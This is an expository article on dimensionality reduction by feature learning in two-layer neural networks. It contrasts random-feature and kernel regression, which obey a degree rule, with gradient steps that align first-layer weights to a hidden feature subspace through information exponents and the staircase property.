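# Dimensionality reduction by feature learning in two-layer neural networks

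## The network, the hidden variables and the two stages of learning

A two-layer neural network takes d numbers, computes many weighted sums of them, applies the same nonlinear function to each sum and adds up the results with a second set of weights. With enough such sums, it can approximate any continuous function. Dimensionality reduction by feature learning can happen during training when the quantity to predict depends on the d inputs only through a few combinations of them. Gradient descent, the standard training method, can then turn the first set of weights toward those combinations, leaving a problem with a few variables instead of d.

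A general cubic polynomial has about 168 million coefficients in 1,000 variables, but only 286 in ten. To estimate a cubic function of ten unknown linear combinations of 1,000 inputs, a method that can find the combinations needs roughly 10,000 numbers to specify them and 286 more for the polynomial. A method that cannot find them has to estimate all 168 million coefficients. The theory concerns how many training examples gradient descent needs to align the first-layer weights with these combinations, which targets allow the weights to align at all, and what happens when they align only partially.

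### The network and its target

Write x for the input and call its number of coordinates, d, the input dimension. The network is

f(x) = Σ aᵢ σ(wᵢ·x), with i running from 1 to p.

Each of the p terms is a neuron. The vector wᵢ holds that neuron's d first-layer weights, wᵢ·x is the weighted sum of its inputs, σ is a fixed activation function such as max(0, u), and aᵢ is the neuron's output weight. The vectors wᵢ form the rows of the first-layer matrix W, which is p-by-d. Many papers add a constant inside σ or divide the network's output by √p, but the ideas below stay the same. Training uses n examples, each an input x with its label y. Gradient descent computes how the squared error on these examples changes with each weight, then moves the weights a step in the direction that lowers the error.

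In the standard setting the coordinates of x are independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variance 1, and the label is

y = f∗(x) = g∗(w∗₁·x, …, w∗ᵣ·x),

where r is much smaller than d. Statisticians call this a multi-index model, or a single-index model when r = 1, and they call g∗ the link function. It is much older than the theory of neural networks. Bruna and Hsu (2025), in *Survey on algorithms for multi-index models*, connect it to sufficient dimension reduction, a branch of statistics that draws on Li's work of 1991 and looks for the few linear combinations of the inputs that carry all the information about the label.

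Stacking the vectors w∗₁, …, w∗ᵣ as rows gives the r × d hidden feature matrix W∗. One can always choose these rows to be orthonormal, meaning of length one and perpendicular to one another. The r numbers z = W∗x are the reduced variables, and the target is g∗(z). Because the rows are orthonormal, the entries of z are independent standard Gaussians. If W∗ were known, the problem would therefore be to learn a function of r Gaussian variables instead of d.

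The data determine the space that the rows of W∗ span, provided r is the smallest number of combinations that can express the target. This r-dimensional space is the feature subspace, and the first layer's task is to find it. No amount of data can determine the rows themselves. For example, the target z₁z₂ equals (u² − v²)/2, where u = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and v = (z₁ − z₂)/√2 come from an equally good pair of orthonormal rows.

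### Why the structure lies in the target

Gaussian inputs of this kind are isotropic, meaning their distribution is the same in every direction. Principal component analysis, which looks for directions of unusually large variance, would find none however many inputs it had. *Neural Networks can Learn Representations with Gradient Descent* (Damian, Lee and Soltanolkotabi, 2022) points out that the inputs alone then carry no information about the hidden directions, which must be learned from correlations between inputs and labels.

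Unlike isotropic inputs, photographs vary mostly in their low spatial frequencies, which also contain much of the information that determines their labels. Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2020) showed in *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?* that when inputs and target share a low-dimensional structure, methods that never adapt their features also benefit from it. The isotropic assumption is unrealistic, but it makes for a clean comparison because a network can then benefit from a small r only by learning the feature subspace from the labels.

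### Fixed r and growing r

The theory works in the limit of large d, where r can either stay fixed, say at 2 or 5, or grow as a power of d, r = d^ε with ε between 0 and 1. Dandi, Krzakala and colleagues (2023) keep r fixed in *How Two-Layer Neural Networks Learn, One (Giant) Step at a Time*. When r grows, d = 10,000 and ε = 1/2 give r = 100, still only one per cent of the input dimension.

An arbitrary function of 100 variables would be out of reach even for someone who knew z, so work on growing r gives g∗ a particular form. Dandi, Pesce and colleagues (2025), in *The Computational Advantage of Depth*, use the hierarchical target

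f∗(x) = g∗(h∗), with h∗ = a∗·Pₖ(W∗x)/√r.

The product W∗x reduces the d inputs to the r reduced variables z₁, …, zᵣ. The formula then applies Pₖ, a polynomial of degree k in one variable, to each of these separately. The vector a∗ holds r weights, which are drawn at random in the general definition and all equal to 1 in the paper's main theorem. Its product with the list Pₖ(z₁), …, Pₖ(zᵣ) is a weighted sum. If Pₖ(z) averages to zero, this sum has a typical size proportional to √r, so dividing by √r keeps h∗ of order one, and for large r the central limit theorem makes h∗ nearly Gaussian. The outer function g∗ then maps h∗ to the label.

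For instance, if r = 4, P₂(z) = z² − 1 and all weights equal 1, then h∗ = (z₁² + z₂² + z₃² + z₄² − 4)/2. The paper's name for the construction, "single-index Gaussian hierarchical target", can be misleading because the single index is h∗. The target is a multi-index model with d^ε hidden directions if we count the rows of W∗.

### Hermite polynomials

The running example in that paper sets g∗ = tanh, ε = 1/2 and P₃ = He₂ + He₃, the sum of two Hermite polynomials. These are the natural building blocks for functions of Gaussian variables. After the constant He₀(z) = 1, the first three are

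He₁(z) = z, He₂(z) = z² − 1, He₃(z) = z³ − 3z.

The Hermite polynomials Heₖ are orthogonal under the Gaussian distribution, meaning that for a standard Gaussian z, the product Heⱼ(z)Heₖ(z) averages to zero when j and k differ, and to k! when they are equal. Ordinary powers lack this property. For example, the product of z and z³ averages to 3, because z³ = He₃(z) + 3He₁(z) includes a linear term. Any function g whose square has a finite Gaussian average has a unique expansion in Hermite polynomials, in which the coefficient of Heₖ is the average of g(z)Heₖ(z) divided by k!. (Some authors divide Heₖ by √k! so that its square averages to 1.) With several variables, the expansion uses products such as He₂(z₁)He₁(z₂), whose degree is the sum of the degrees of the factors. In this field, the quadratic and cubic parts of a target are the terms of degree 2 and 3 in its Hermite expansion.

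The decomposition also shows how much information a guess at a hidden direction gives. For unit vectors u and v, the average of Heₖ(u·x)Heₖ(v·x) is k! times (u·v)^k. Suppose v is the hidden direction and u is a guess with u·v = 0.01. Up to the factor k!, the correlation is 0.01 for a target of degree 1 and one millionth for a target of degree 3. Bruna and Hsu illustrate the difficulty with z³ − 3z, whose slope and curvature both average to zero, so an estimator based on either average gives no information about the hidden direction.

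### Overlap, recovery and the sample exponent

The overlap of a first-layer weight vector w measures how far it has turned toward the feature subspace during training. It is the length of w's projection onto that subspace divided by the length of w, ‖W∗w‖/‖w‖, and ranges from 0 to 1. Dandi et al. (2023) use its square. A random vector in d dimensions has an overlap of about √(r/d), so with d = 10,000 an untrained neuron starts near 0.01 if r = 1 and near 0.1 if r = 100. For fixed r, this initial overlap tends to zero as d grows.

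Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020), in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*, distinguish two levels of success in recovering a single hidden direction. Weak recovery means that, with probability tending to 1, the overlap stays above some fixed positive number as d grows. Strong recovery means that the overlap tends to 1. The probability that a random guess achieves even weak recovery is exponentially small in d.

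With several hidden directions, high overlap in each neuron does not guarantee that the network has learned them all. All p neurons could lie entirely inside the feature subspace and still point the same way, so that the network would have found only one of the r directions. Bruna and Hsu's criterion for weak recovery of a subspace therefore requires that even the worst-covered direction in it have a correlation with the estimate that does not vanish as d grows.

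The theory expresses the number of samples as a power of d, n = d^κ, where κ = log n / log d is the sample exponent. For d = 10,000, a million samples correspond to κ = 1.5 and a hundred million to κ = 2. Constant factors in n have little effect on κ when d is large. Ten times as many samples raise κ by only 0.25 at d = 10,000, and by less at larger d. A threshold at κ = 1.5 therefore describes how the required number of samples scales with d, but is a poor guide to the exact number a given problem needs.

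### Training one layer at a time

Practitioners usually update all the weights of a network together and go over the same data many times, but proofs about feature learning mostly use a simpler procedure called layerwise training. In the 2023 paper's version, the weight vectors wᵢ start as random unit vectors and the output weights aᵢ as small random numbers. The neurons come in pairs with equal wᵢ and opposite aᵢ, so the untrained network outputs exactly zero and the first gradient depends on the labels alone. Gradient descent then takes T steps on the first layer while the output weights stay fixed. Each step uses a fresh batch of n examples, so this phase uses Tn examples in total. Finally, the first layer is held fixed and ridge regression, a least-squares fit with a penalty on large weights, sets the aᵢ. This is a convex problem with an explicit solution.

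Fresh batches keep the current weights independent of the examples in the next gradient, so that gradient is an average of independent terms. This independence can reduce the number of samples a proof requires. For a target of degree q, Damian and colleagues need about d²r + d·r^q samples when both layers train on the same data, and about d²r + r^q when the output layer gets new data. They suspect that the extra factor d comes from their proof method rather than from the training itself. In the 2025 paper's simulations of three-layer networks, updating all layers together performed about as well as training them separately.

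### Find the subspace, then fit in it

In the first stage of learning, gradient steps give each vector wᵢ a substantial component in the feature subspace, provided n exceeds roughly d times r, the number of entries in W∗. These components still point in random directions within the subspace, so neuron i now computes approximately σ(vᵢ·z + noise), where vᵢ is a random vector with r entries. In the second stage, fitting the output weights therefore amounts to fitting a random-feature model (a two-layer network whose first layer is random and fixed) in the r reduced variables. Since a random-feature model in m variables needs about m^q samples to fit the part of a target up to degree q, the second stage needs about r^q samples instead of d^q.

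Dandi and colleagues described the mechanism in this form in 2025. They present it as a heuristic argument for two-layer networks. Their main theorem covers a three-layer network trained layer by layer, and its first part is that the first layer recovers W∗. *Deep Learning of Compositional Targets with Hierarchical Spectral Methods*, a 2026 follow-up by Tabanelli, Dandi and colleagues, replaces gradient descent with estimates built from the eigenvectors of label-weighted matrices and lets the hidden features be polynomials of x. It again reduces the problem in stages, but the recovery of the hidden features depends on a conjecture.

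Ghorbani and colleagues had already argued in 2020 that networks escape the curse of dimensionality by learning the best low-dimensional representation, and they let r grow as a power of d. For networks, they proved that the number of neurons sufficient to approximate the target depends on r and not on d, but they did not prove that training finds those neurons. In 2022, Damian and colleagues proved a version that includes training. They observed that after a single gradient step, the network resembles a random-feature model whose features lie in the feature subspace. Their theorem requires the quadratic part of the target to involve all r directions. The following year, Dandi and colleagues described the same reduction for fixed r, including the case in which the first layer has learned only some of the directions, but left part of that description as a conjecture.

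The 2025 paper lowered the first-stage count from the 2022 theorem's d²r to about dr for its hierarchical targets. It also extended the reduction to deeper networks. A third layer can learn the single number h∗ from the r reduced variables, so the problem's dimension falls from d to r and then to 1.

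## What a network with a fixed random first layer can learn

The natural comparison for a network that learns its features is the random-feature model, whose first-layer vectors wᵢ stay at their random starting values, usually drawn uniformly from all vectors of length one. The numbers σ(w₁·x), …, σ(wₚ·x) are the random features of the input x. Random-feature regression fits only the output weights aᵢ, by minimising

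Σⱼ (yⱼ − f(xⱼ))² + λ Σᵢ aᵢ²,

where j runs over the n training examples and λ ≥ 0 is the ridge penalty. The prediction f(x) is nonlinear in x but linear in the unknown aᵢ.

Rahimi and Recht introduced the method in 2007 as a cheap approximation to kernel methods. A kernel K(x, x′) measures the similarity of two inputs, and kernel ridge regression predicts with a weighted sum of similarities to the training inputs, f(x) = Σⱼ cⱼK(x, xⱼ). Random-feature regression also has this form. Its kernel is the average of σ(wᵢ·x)σ(wᵢ·x′) over the p neurons, and as p grows this average approaches the expectation

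K(x, x′) = E[σ(w·x) σ(w·x′)]

over a random w. A network with infinitely many random neurons therefore performs kernel ridge regression with the kernel K. Since w has the same distribution in every direction, rotating x and x′ together leaves K unchanged. This symmetry is the reason the method gains nothing from hidden directions.

### The degree rule

*Generalization error of random features and kernel methods* (Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari, 2021) proves that a network with p = d^κ₂ neurons, trained on n = d^κ₁ samples, fits the part of the target up to degree q, where q is min(κ₁, κ₂) rounded down to a whole number. The remaining test error is the mean square of the part of the target above degree q. At κ₁ = 1.5, for example, the network can learn the constant and linear parts of the target, but almost none of the quadratic part however many neurons it has.

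One simulation with d = 50 used a target with a single hidden direction, a polynomial whose parts of degree 1, 2, 3 and 4 carry 40, 40, 10 and 10 per cent of its variance. By the rule, the relative error should drop to 0.6 once n and p are well above d, to 0.2 above d², to 0.1 above d³, and to zero only above d⁴ = 6.25 million. As predicted, the measured error was still clearly above zero with n and p near d³ = 125,000.

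Samples and neurons play nearly symmetric roles in the rule. The network can't learn the polynomial if there are too few samples to determine it or too few neurons to express it. Once p exceeds n by a small power of d, adding neurons doesn't change the test error. Rudi and Rosasco concluded in 2017 that about √n log n neurons were enough. Their result holds d fixed and concerns the worst target in a certain class, whereas the degree rule gives the error for each individual target when d is large.

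The activation function's Hermite expansion must contain terms of every degree up to q. The expansion of the common choice max(0, u) has no odd terms above degree 1, because the function equals u/2 plus the even function |u|/2. No number of such neurons can therefore produce the cubic part of a target. Mei and colleagues avoided this problem in their simulation by shifting the function to max(0, u − 0.5).

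The theorem covers inputs distributed uniformly on the sphere of radius √d or on the corners of a hypercube. Gaussian inputs are close to the spherical case because their direction is uniform and their length varies little. At d = 10,000, the length is 100, give or take 0.7. Dandi and colleagues, among others who study Gaussian targets, use the rule in the same form.

### Whole-number exponents, and n close to p

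The theorem also requires n and p to be well separated from whole powers of d and from each other. Hu, Lu and Misiakiewicz (2024) worked out the excluded cases in *Asymptotics of Random Feature Regression Beyond the Linear Scaling Regime*. Their proof assumes that the target's coefficients from degree q upward are random, and they conjecture that the result holds for every fixed target.

When n is a constant multiple of d^q and p is much larger, the network fits everything below degree q and a fraction of the degree-q part. This fraction depends on the ratio of n to d^q/q!, the activation function and the ridge penalty. As n grows, the test error can peak near n = d^q/q!, which is 50 million samples for q = 2 and d = 10,000.

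A different peak appears at n = p, where the network has just enough output weights to fit every training label exactly. As p increases past n, the test error rises to this peak and then falls again, a pattern known as double descent. The peak grows without limit as λ tends to zero, but it disappears if one chooses the best λ at each point. Apart from these peaks, Hu and colleagues summarise the test error as roughly the larger of the error with n samples and unlimited neurons and the error with p neurons and unlimited samples.

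### Counting polynomials

Counting the unknowns gives the same thresholds. A general polynomial in d variables has "d + q − 1 choose q" terms of degree exactly q, which is about d^q/q! for large d. A general cubic polynomial in 1,000 variables has 168 million coefficients, and 167 million of them belong to terms of degree 3. The n samples give n equations, and p neurons can form at most a p-dimensional space of functions. Both n and p must therefore reach about d^q/q! before the network can fit every polynomial of degree q.

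Counting does not explain why each individual polynomial should be that hard to learn. The target He₃(x₁) has only one non-zero coefficient among the 167 million. A method designed for sparse targets could exploit this, but random-feature regression cannot, because of the eigenvalues of its kernel.

### Eigenvalues that depend only on degree

A function ψ is an eigenfunction of K if averaging K(x, x′)ψ(x′) over random inputs x′ gives a constant times ψ(x). The constant is the eigenvalue, and kernel regression learns eigenfunctions with large eigenvalues first. For inputs on the sphere, the eigenfunctions are polynomials, sorted by degree as Hermite polynomials are. Rotations don't change K, so rotating an eigenfunction gives another with the same eigenvalue. The rotated copies of one such polynomial of degree k span all the others of that degree, so they all share one eigenvalue ρₖ.

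These eigenvalues must be small because they divide a fixed total. The eigenvalues of degree k add up to mₖ, the average square of the degree-k part of the activation function, which does not grow with d. With about d^k/k! eigenfunctions sharing this total,

ρₖ ≈ mₖ k!/d^k.

Mei and colleagues show that kernel ridge regression multiplies the target's coefficient on each eigenfunction of degree k by approximately

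nρₖ / (nρₖ + γ),

where γ is the ridge penalty λ plus the sum of all eigenvalues above degree q. For a rough illustration, set m₁, m₂ and γ to 1, with d = 10,000 and n = 1,000,000. For the linear part nρ₁ is 100, and regression recovers 99 per cent of each coefficient. For the quadratic part nρ₂ is 0.02, and it recovers 2 per cent.

Two different training inputs are nearly perpendicular in high dimension, so the high-degree part of their similarity is almost zero, but the high-degree part of an input's similarity to itself need not be small. In the n × n matrix of similarities, the high-degree part is therefore close to a multiple of the identity matrix. The high degrees enter γ because a ridge penalty also adds a multiple of the identity. This is why the rule holds even at λ = 0, when the network reproduces every noisy training label. The high-degree part of the fit supplies the correction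 needed at each training input and contributes almost nothing elsewhere.

Mei and colleagues also proved a lower bound showing that every function of the form Σⱼ cⱼK(x, xⱼ) misses essentially the whole part of the target above degree q, even if the weights cⱼ are chosen with full knowledge of the target.

### Hypercontractivity

The shrinkage formula replaces averages over the n samples with averages over the whole input distribution. For this to work, the sample average of ψᵢ(x)ψⱼ(x) must be close to its true value, which is 1 when i = j and 0 otherwise. This must hold for all of the roughly d^q/q! eigenfunctions at once, even though n is only moderately larger than their number.

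That would fail for functions whose variance comes from rare inputs. For example, a function that equals 1,000 on one input in a million and 0 on all others has an average square of 1, but there is a 99 per cent chance that it equals 0 on every input in a random sample of 10,000.

Low-degree polynomials of Gaussian variables cannot behave like this. If f is a polynomial of degree ℓ in any number of independent standard Gaussians, then for every m ≥ 2

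(E|f|^m)^(2/m) ≤ (m − 1)^ℓ E[f²].

This inequality is called hypercontractivity. For m = 4, it says that the ratio of the average of f⁴ to the square of the average of f² is at most 9^ℓ. For the polynomial He₂(z), this ratio is 15 and the bound is 81. For the function with the rare spike, the ratio is a million. Applying the inequality with large m also shows that the probability of |f| exceeding t times its typical size falls at least as fast as exp(−c t^(2/ℓ)) for large t, where c depends only on ℓ.

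The bound does not depend on the dimension d, so it limits the tails of a quadratic polynomial in 10,000 variables as tightly as those of a quadratic in one. Mei and colleagues combine this with general results on sums of random matrices to prove that the sample averages concentrate around their true values. They need the same property for functions of the weights wᵢ, since the p neurons are also a random sample. The factor (m − 1)^ℓ grows quickly with the degree, so the argument works only for low degrees. For high degrees, the proof uses the near-identity matrix instead.

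### Why a hidden subspace brings no saving

Since the eigenvalue depends only on degree, the target z₁z₂ is as hard to learn as a quadratic polynomial that involves all d variables, even though the two reduced variables have only three independent quadratic terms. Random-feature regression needs n and p of order d², or about a hundred million each at d = 10,000. The target tanh(h∗) from the previous section, with P₃ = He₂ + He₃, is no easier to learn. Its lowest-degree part is quadratic, so Dandi and colleagues estimate that the first useful fit needs about d² samples, although only √d combinations of the inputs matter.

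The effect is easy to reproduce at moderate size. In their 2023 simulations, Dandi and colleagues trained random-feature models on the target z₁ + z₁z₂ with d = 256 and between 4d and 16d samples. The models fitted z₁ but not the product z₁z₂.

*When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it* (Wen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compares two targets on Gaussian inputs, with n and p both of order d². One target depends on a single direction, and the other is a polynomial in all d variables with random coefficients. In both, the quadratic part has four times the variance of the cubic part. A standard approximation, Gaussian equivalence, replaces the Hermite polynomials of the input with independent Gaussian variables of the same mean and variance. It keeps only the variance of each target at each degree, so it predicts the same test error for both. With d = 50 and n = 1,250, simulations matched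 the prediction for both targets when training and testing used squared error.

The agreement broke down for the single-direction target when training used the hinge loss, a standard loss for classification, or when test error was measured by counting misclassified inputs. Wen and colleagues explain the failure with a simpler model, ridge regression on all quadratic polynomials. If the target is He₂(u·x) for a hidden direction u, the prediction on a new input is a shrunken copy of He₂(u·x) plus Gaussian noise. If the target is a random quadratic polynomial, the shrunken copy is itself nearly Gaussian. The two predictions have the same variance and the same correlation with their targets, so the hidden direction does not reduce the squared error. Other losses depend on the full distribution, whose shape the hidden direction does change. Wen and colleagues proved that keeping the hidden direction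 and replacing only the rest with Gaussians gives the correct errors.

### The gap between kernels and trained networks

Dandi and colleagues credit Bach (2017) with showing that kernel methods do not adapt to targets that depend on a low-dimensional projection of the input. Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues later proved the degree rule in the two limiting cases of unlimited samples and unlimited neurons, in *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension* (2019). Their lower bound applies to every rotation-invariant kernel. For the target x₁³ − 3x₁, which depends on one coordinate, no such kernel beats a constant prediction until n is close to d³.

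The bound also applies to some networks that train their first layer. Very wide networks can fit their data while their weights barely move from their random starting values, a regime known as lazy training. They then behave like kernel methods, and with the usual Gaussian starting weights the kernel has the rotation symmetry at any depth. Training the first layer can therefore avoid the degree rule only if the weights move far enough to change the features.

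For comparison with a trained network, Ghorbani and colleagues took a single neuron, σ(w∗·x), as the target. A network with one neuron represents it exactly, and earlier work had shown that gradient descent can find w∗ efficiently. If σ is not a polynomial, a random-feature model whose number of neurons is any fixed power of d has an error that does not vanish as d grows. *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks* (2019), by Yehudai and Shamir, independently reached the related conclusion that even exponentially many random neurons cannot approximate some target neuron well unless the output weights are exponentially large. Their target can depend on the random weights, whereas Ghorbani and colleagues' result holds for any target neuron fixed in advance.

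Ghorbani and colleagues pointed out that, for targets with several hidden directions, anyone who knew the feature subspace would gain a large advantage by drawing the random weights from it. They expected gradient descent to find suitable weights by itself for some targets.

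## How gradient steps turn the first-layer weights toward the hidden subspace

An untrained neuron has an overlap of about √(r/d) with the feature subspace, and random-feature regression does not change it. A single gradient step on the first layer can raise the overlap to a level that does not shrink as d grows, provided the batch is large enough. The batch size needed depends on the lowest degree in the target's Hermite expansion. It is about d examples if the target has a linear part, d² if its lowest part is quadratic, and d³ if it is cubic. For some targets, a few steps with about d examples each can raise the overlap as much as one step with d² or more. In what follows, r stays fixed as d grows and every step uses fresh examples.

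### The gradient for one neuron

Since the untrained network outputs zero, the error on each example equals the label. With half the mean squared error as the loss, a step of size η moves neuron i from wᵢ to wᵢ + ηgᵢ, where

gᵢ = (aᵢ/n) Σⱼ yⱼ σ′(wᵢ·xⱼ) xⱼ

and j runs over the batch. Apart from the factor aᵢ, this is an average of the inputs, each weighted by its label and by the slope of the activation function.

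Its expected value follows from Stein's lemma, a form of integration by parts. For a standard Gaussian vector x and a smooth function h, the average of h(x)x equals the average gradient of h. Dandi and colleagues apply the lemma to the product f∗(x)σ′(w·x), which gives

E[f∗(x) σ′(w·x) x] = E[σ′(w·x) ∇f∗(x)] + E[f∗(x) σ″(w·x)] w.

The first term lies entirely in the feature subspace, because f∗ changes only when the reduced variables z = W∗x change. The second term only lengthens or shortens w. So, on average, a gradient step can turn a neuron only toward the feature subspace.

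To see how strongly, take a target with one hidden direction, f∗(x) = g(v·x), and let bₖ and cₖ be the coefficients of Heₖ in g and in σ. Write m for w·v. Since the derivative of Heₖ is kHeₖ₋₁, the rule for averaging products of Hermite polynomials turns the first term into

(c₁b₁ + 4c₂b₂m + 18c₃b₃m² + …) v,

where the general coefficient is k·k!·cₖbₖm^(k−1). Before training, m is about 1/√d, so each power of m costs a factor of √d. The lowest degree present in the target therefore dominates, as long as the activation function also contains that degree. This lowest positive degree is the target's information exponent ℓ, which Dandi and colleagues call the leap index. The useful part of the gradient, the signal, has a size of about d^(−(ℓ−1)/2), leaving out the factor aᵢ.

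With several hidden directions, the structure is the same, but averaged derivatives of the target replace the numbers bₖ. The degree-1 term contains the average gradient of f∗, and the degree-2 term contains Hw, where H is the average Hessian (matrix of second derivatives) of f∗.

### Signal, noise and batch size

Each input has a length of about √d. Averaging n independent terms of this length leaves a random error of length about √(d/n), spread evenly over all d directions. The signal matches this noise when

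d^(−(ℓ−1)/2) ≈ √(d/n), or n ≈ d^ℓ.

After a step so large that the initial weights no longer matter, the overlap is roughly s/√(s² + d/n), where s is the signal and √(d/n) is the noise. With all constants set to 1 and d = 10,000, the signal for ℓ = 1 is 1, and 10,000 examples give an overlap of 0.7. For ℓ = 2, the signal is 0.01. A million examples leave noise of 0.1 and give an overlap of only 0.1, and reaching 0.7 takes a hundred million. For ℓ = 3, reaching 0.7 takes 10¹² examples.

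The step must also be large enough for the signal to match the initial weights in size. A neuron starts with weights of length 1, and its output weight aᵢ is of order 1/p when the network is a plain sum of p neurons. The signal reaches that size only if η is about p·d^((ℓ−1)/2). A step of this size is the "giant step" in the title of the 2023 paper.

Dandi and colleagues formalized this comparison in two theorems. The first is a negative result. If n is at most of order d^(ℓ−δ) for some δ > 0, then with high probability the squared overlap of every neuron after one step is at most of order d^(−min(1,δ)/2), up to logarithmic factors. The overlap therefore tends to zero for any choice of step size.

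The second theorem covers batches of order d^ℓ or more, with η = p·d^((ℓ−1)/2) and an activation function whose degree-ℓ coefficient is not zero. The squared overlap of neuron i is then at least Xᵢ, where the Xᵢ are independent draws from a distribution that has a positive mean and does not depend on d. The theorem also shows that the neurons' components in the feature subspace span the smaller space of directions that occur in the degree-ℓ part of the target, and lie in that space up to an error of about 1/√d.

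The condition on σ excludes max(0, u) when ℓ = 3, because that function has no cubic part.

When n is of order d^ℓ, the noise in the gradient is as large as the signal, so the gradient vector as a whole does not converge to its expected value. The proof therefore controls only the length of each weight vector and its projection onto the r-dimensional feature subspace, which together determine the overlap. Updating after every example needs fewer examples for large ℓ, about d^(ℓ−1), but the updates must run one after another, whereas the terms of a large batch can be computed in parallel.

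### A linear part gives every neuron the same direction

When ℓ = 1, the leading term of the gradient is c₁ times the average gradient of f∗, which by Stein's lemma equals the average of yx. This term does not depend on w, so all neurons receive the same direction, and only the sign and size of the factor aᵢ differ between them. For the target z₁ + z₂ + z₁² − z₂², this direction is (1, 1)/√2 in the coordinates (z₁, z₂).

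A larger batch doesn't help, because the next term, which involves Hw and does differ between neurons, is smaller by a factor of √d even in the exact expected gradient. If η is just large enough for the linear term to change the weights by a constant amount, the quadratic term changes them by about 1/√d, which is no more than their random initial components.

In *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning*, Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues (2022) had already found this single direction in networks where n, d and p grow in fixed proportion. They proved that the first gradient, written as a matrix with one row per neuron, is close to a rank-one matrix, the outer product of the output weights and the average of yx. The relative error, measured by the largest singular value, is at most of order log²n/√n.

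The updated weight matrix is then the random initial matrix plus a rank-one term, called a spike. When the step size is above a threshold, one singular value separates from the rest, and its singular vector correlates with the linear part of the target. This correlation improves with more data and a larger step size. Below the threshold, the spike can't be distinguished from the random part by its singular value, and the leading singular vector carries no information about the target.

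The matrix can contain the direction even when no individual neuron has turned far. In the smaller of the two step-size regimes that Ba and colleagues studied, each neuron moves by only about 1/√p, so its overlap with the direction still tends to zero. For a single-index target with a linear part and an odd activation function, they proved that refitting the output layer on these trained features gives a lower error than random features. This gain disappears as p/d tends to infinity. The trained features still cannot do better than the best linear function of the inputs, which is also the limit for random features when n is proportional to d.

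In the larger regime, the step is longer by a factor of √p, and each neuron's weights change by an amount comparable to their own length. The test error can then fall below the linear limit. If the activation and link functions are both the error function erf, the test error after one step and a refit on new data is of order d/n, so it becomes small once n is a large multiple of d. With tanh for both, the error also drops below the linear limit, but the proof does not show that it vanishes. Ba and colleagues stress that the result depends on how well the two functions match, and they expect most targets to need more than one step even with only one hidden direction.

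### A quadratic part gives different neurons different directions

When the labels have no linear part, the leading term is proportional to Hw, which depends on the neuron's starting weights. For example, if the target is He₂(z₁) + He₂(z₂), Hw is twice the projection of w onto the feature subspace, so the step amplifies each neuron's small initial component in that subspace without changing the component's direction. These components point in random directions within the subspace, and together they span it.

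Damian and colleagues based their 2022 theorem on this term. For the activation max(0, u), they showed that a neuron's expected gradient is proportional to Hw/√(2π), with an error of order √r/d. Their algorithm first estimates the constant and linear parts of the target and subtracts them from the labels, since the linear term would otherwise dominate the quadratic one. It also applies a weight penalty that cancels the initial weights, so after one step the first layer consists only of the gradient.

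Isolating Hw from the noise takes about d²r examples, which accounts for the first term in their sample count of d²r + r^q.

The theorem requires H to have rank r, meaning that the quadratic part of the target involves every hidden direction. The product z₁z₂ satisfies this, but He₂(z₁) + He₃(z₂) does not, because its average second derivative with respect to z₂ is zero. For the second target, the gradient points every neuron along z₁. Raising n from d² to d³ alone would not change this, because the quadratic signal would still be √d times larger than the cubic one. One would first have to subtract the quadratic part from the labels.

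Damian and colleagues showed what the quadratic part contributes in a small experiment with d = 10, noisy labels and the target He₂(x₁)/2 + He₄(x₁)/(4√3), whose quadratic and quartic parts have equal variance. Random features and a kernel obtained by linearising the network around its starting weights fitted only the quadratic part, so their error stayed at half its original value. The gradient-trained network went from no fit to almost no excess error without stopping at one half, even with 100 neurons. It had learned the x₁ direction from the quadratic part, which left only a function of one variable to fit, and this is easy at any moderate degree.

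After one training run, they also kept the first layer and refitted only the output weights on a new target, He₃ of the same hidden variable. If the first run had used about d examples or fewer, the refit needed about d³ examples, as a kernel method would. If the first run had used d² or more, the refit made progress with a number of new examples that did not grow with d. This is stronger evidence that the first layer had learned the hidden direction than a low error on the original target, because the new labels contain no quadratic part from which to find that direction.

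### One-step simulations

For a target Heₖ(z₁) + Heₖ(z₂), the expansion predicts that a neuron with initial components m₁ and m₂ along the two hidden directions receives a signal proportional to (m₁^(k−1), m₂^(k−1)). This vector is (1, 1) for every neuron when k = 1, but it differs from neuron to neuron when k = 2, where it is (m₁, m₂), and when k = 3, where it is (m₁², m₂²).

Dandi and colleagues checked this with 40 neurons, using Heₖ as the activation function as well, for k from 1 to 4. They measured the cosine of the angle between each neuron's gradient and the two hidden directions at two settings:

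- n = 2¹⁸ and d = 2⁹, so that n = d² = 262,144;
- n = 2²¹ and d = 2⁷, so that n = d³ = 2,097,152.

The gradients were compared with a circle of radius 2/√d, roughly the cosine a random vector would have (0.09 at d = 512 and 0.18 at d = 128). For k = 1, the gradients lay along the diagonal between the two hidden directions at both settings. For k = 2 they spread over the plane at both settings, and for k = 3 only at the second. For k = 4 a slight spread appeared at n = d³, earlier than the theory allows, which the paper attributes to the small value of d.

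A second experiment also trained the output layer. It used d = 512, p = 1,024, the activation function max(0, u) and the target σ∗(z₁) + σ∗(z₂), with σ∗ = He₁ + He₂/2 + He₄/24. The linear part of this target accounts for 65 per cent of its variance, the quadratic part for 32 per cent and the quartic part for 3 per cent.

With one ordinary giant step, the test error fell below that of the best linear predictor once n was well above d, but then plateaued, even when n passed d². The linear part had given all neurons the direction (1, 1)/√2, and more data could not separate them. Subtracting an estimate of the linear part from the labels before the step allowed the neurons to separate. The error then fell below that of a quadratic kernel method at n ≈ d², so the network was also fitting some of the quartic part.

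With a batch size of order d, the subtraction removes the only part of the target from which the network can learn a direction, so the modified algorithm did no better than a linear predictor. Performance also depended on width, and among networks with 128, 256, 512 and 1,024 neurons, only the widest beat the quadratic kernel.

### Several steps and the staircase property

The second step starts from weights that already have a component along a hidden direction v, and this changes which directions can appear in the gradient. Suppose a neuron's component along v is α after the first step, and let s = v·x. The neuron's weighted sum is then αs + ξ, where ξ is the rest of the sum. The slope σ′(αs + ξ), which depends on s, scales each example's contribution to the second gradient.

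For the target z₁ + z₁z₂, the first gradient has no average component along z₂, apart from terms of order 1/√d, because the average of z₁z₂·z₂ is the average of z₁, which is zero. The first step therefore turns the weights toward z₁ only. In the second gradient, the component along z₂ is the average of z₁σ′(αz₁ + ξ), which equals α times the average of σ″(αz₁ + ξ) by Stein's lemma. This is generally not zero and does not shrink with d, so a batch of order d is enough for the second step to turn the weights toward z₂.

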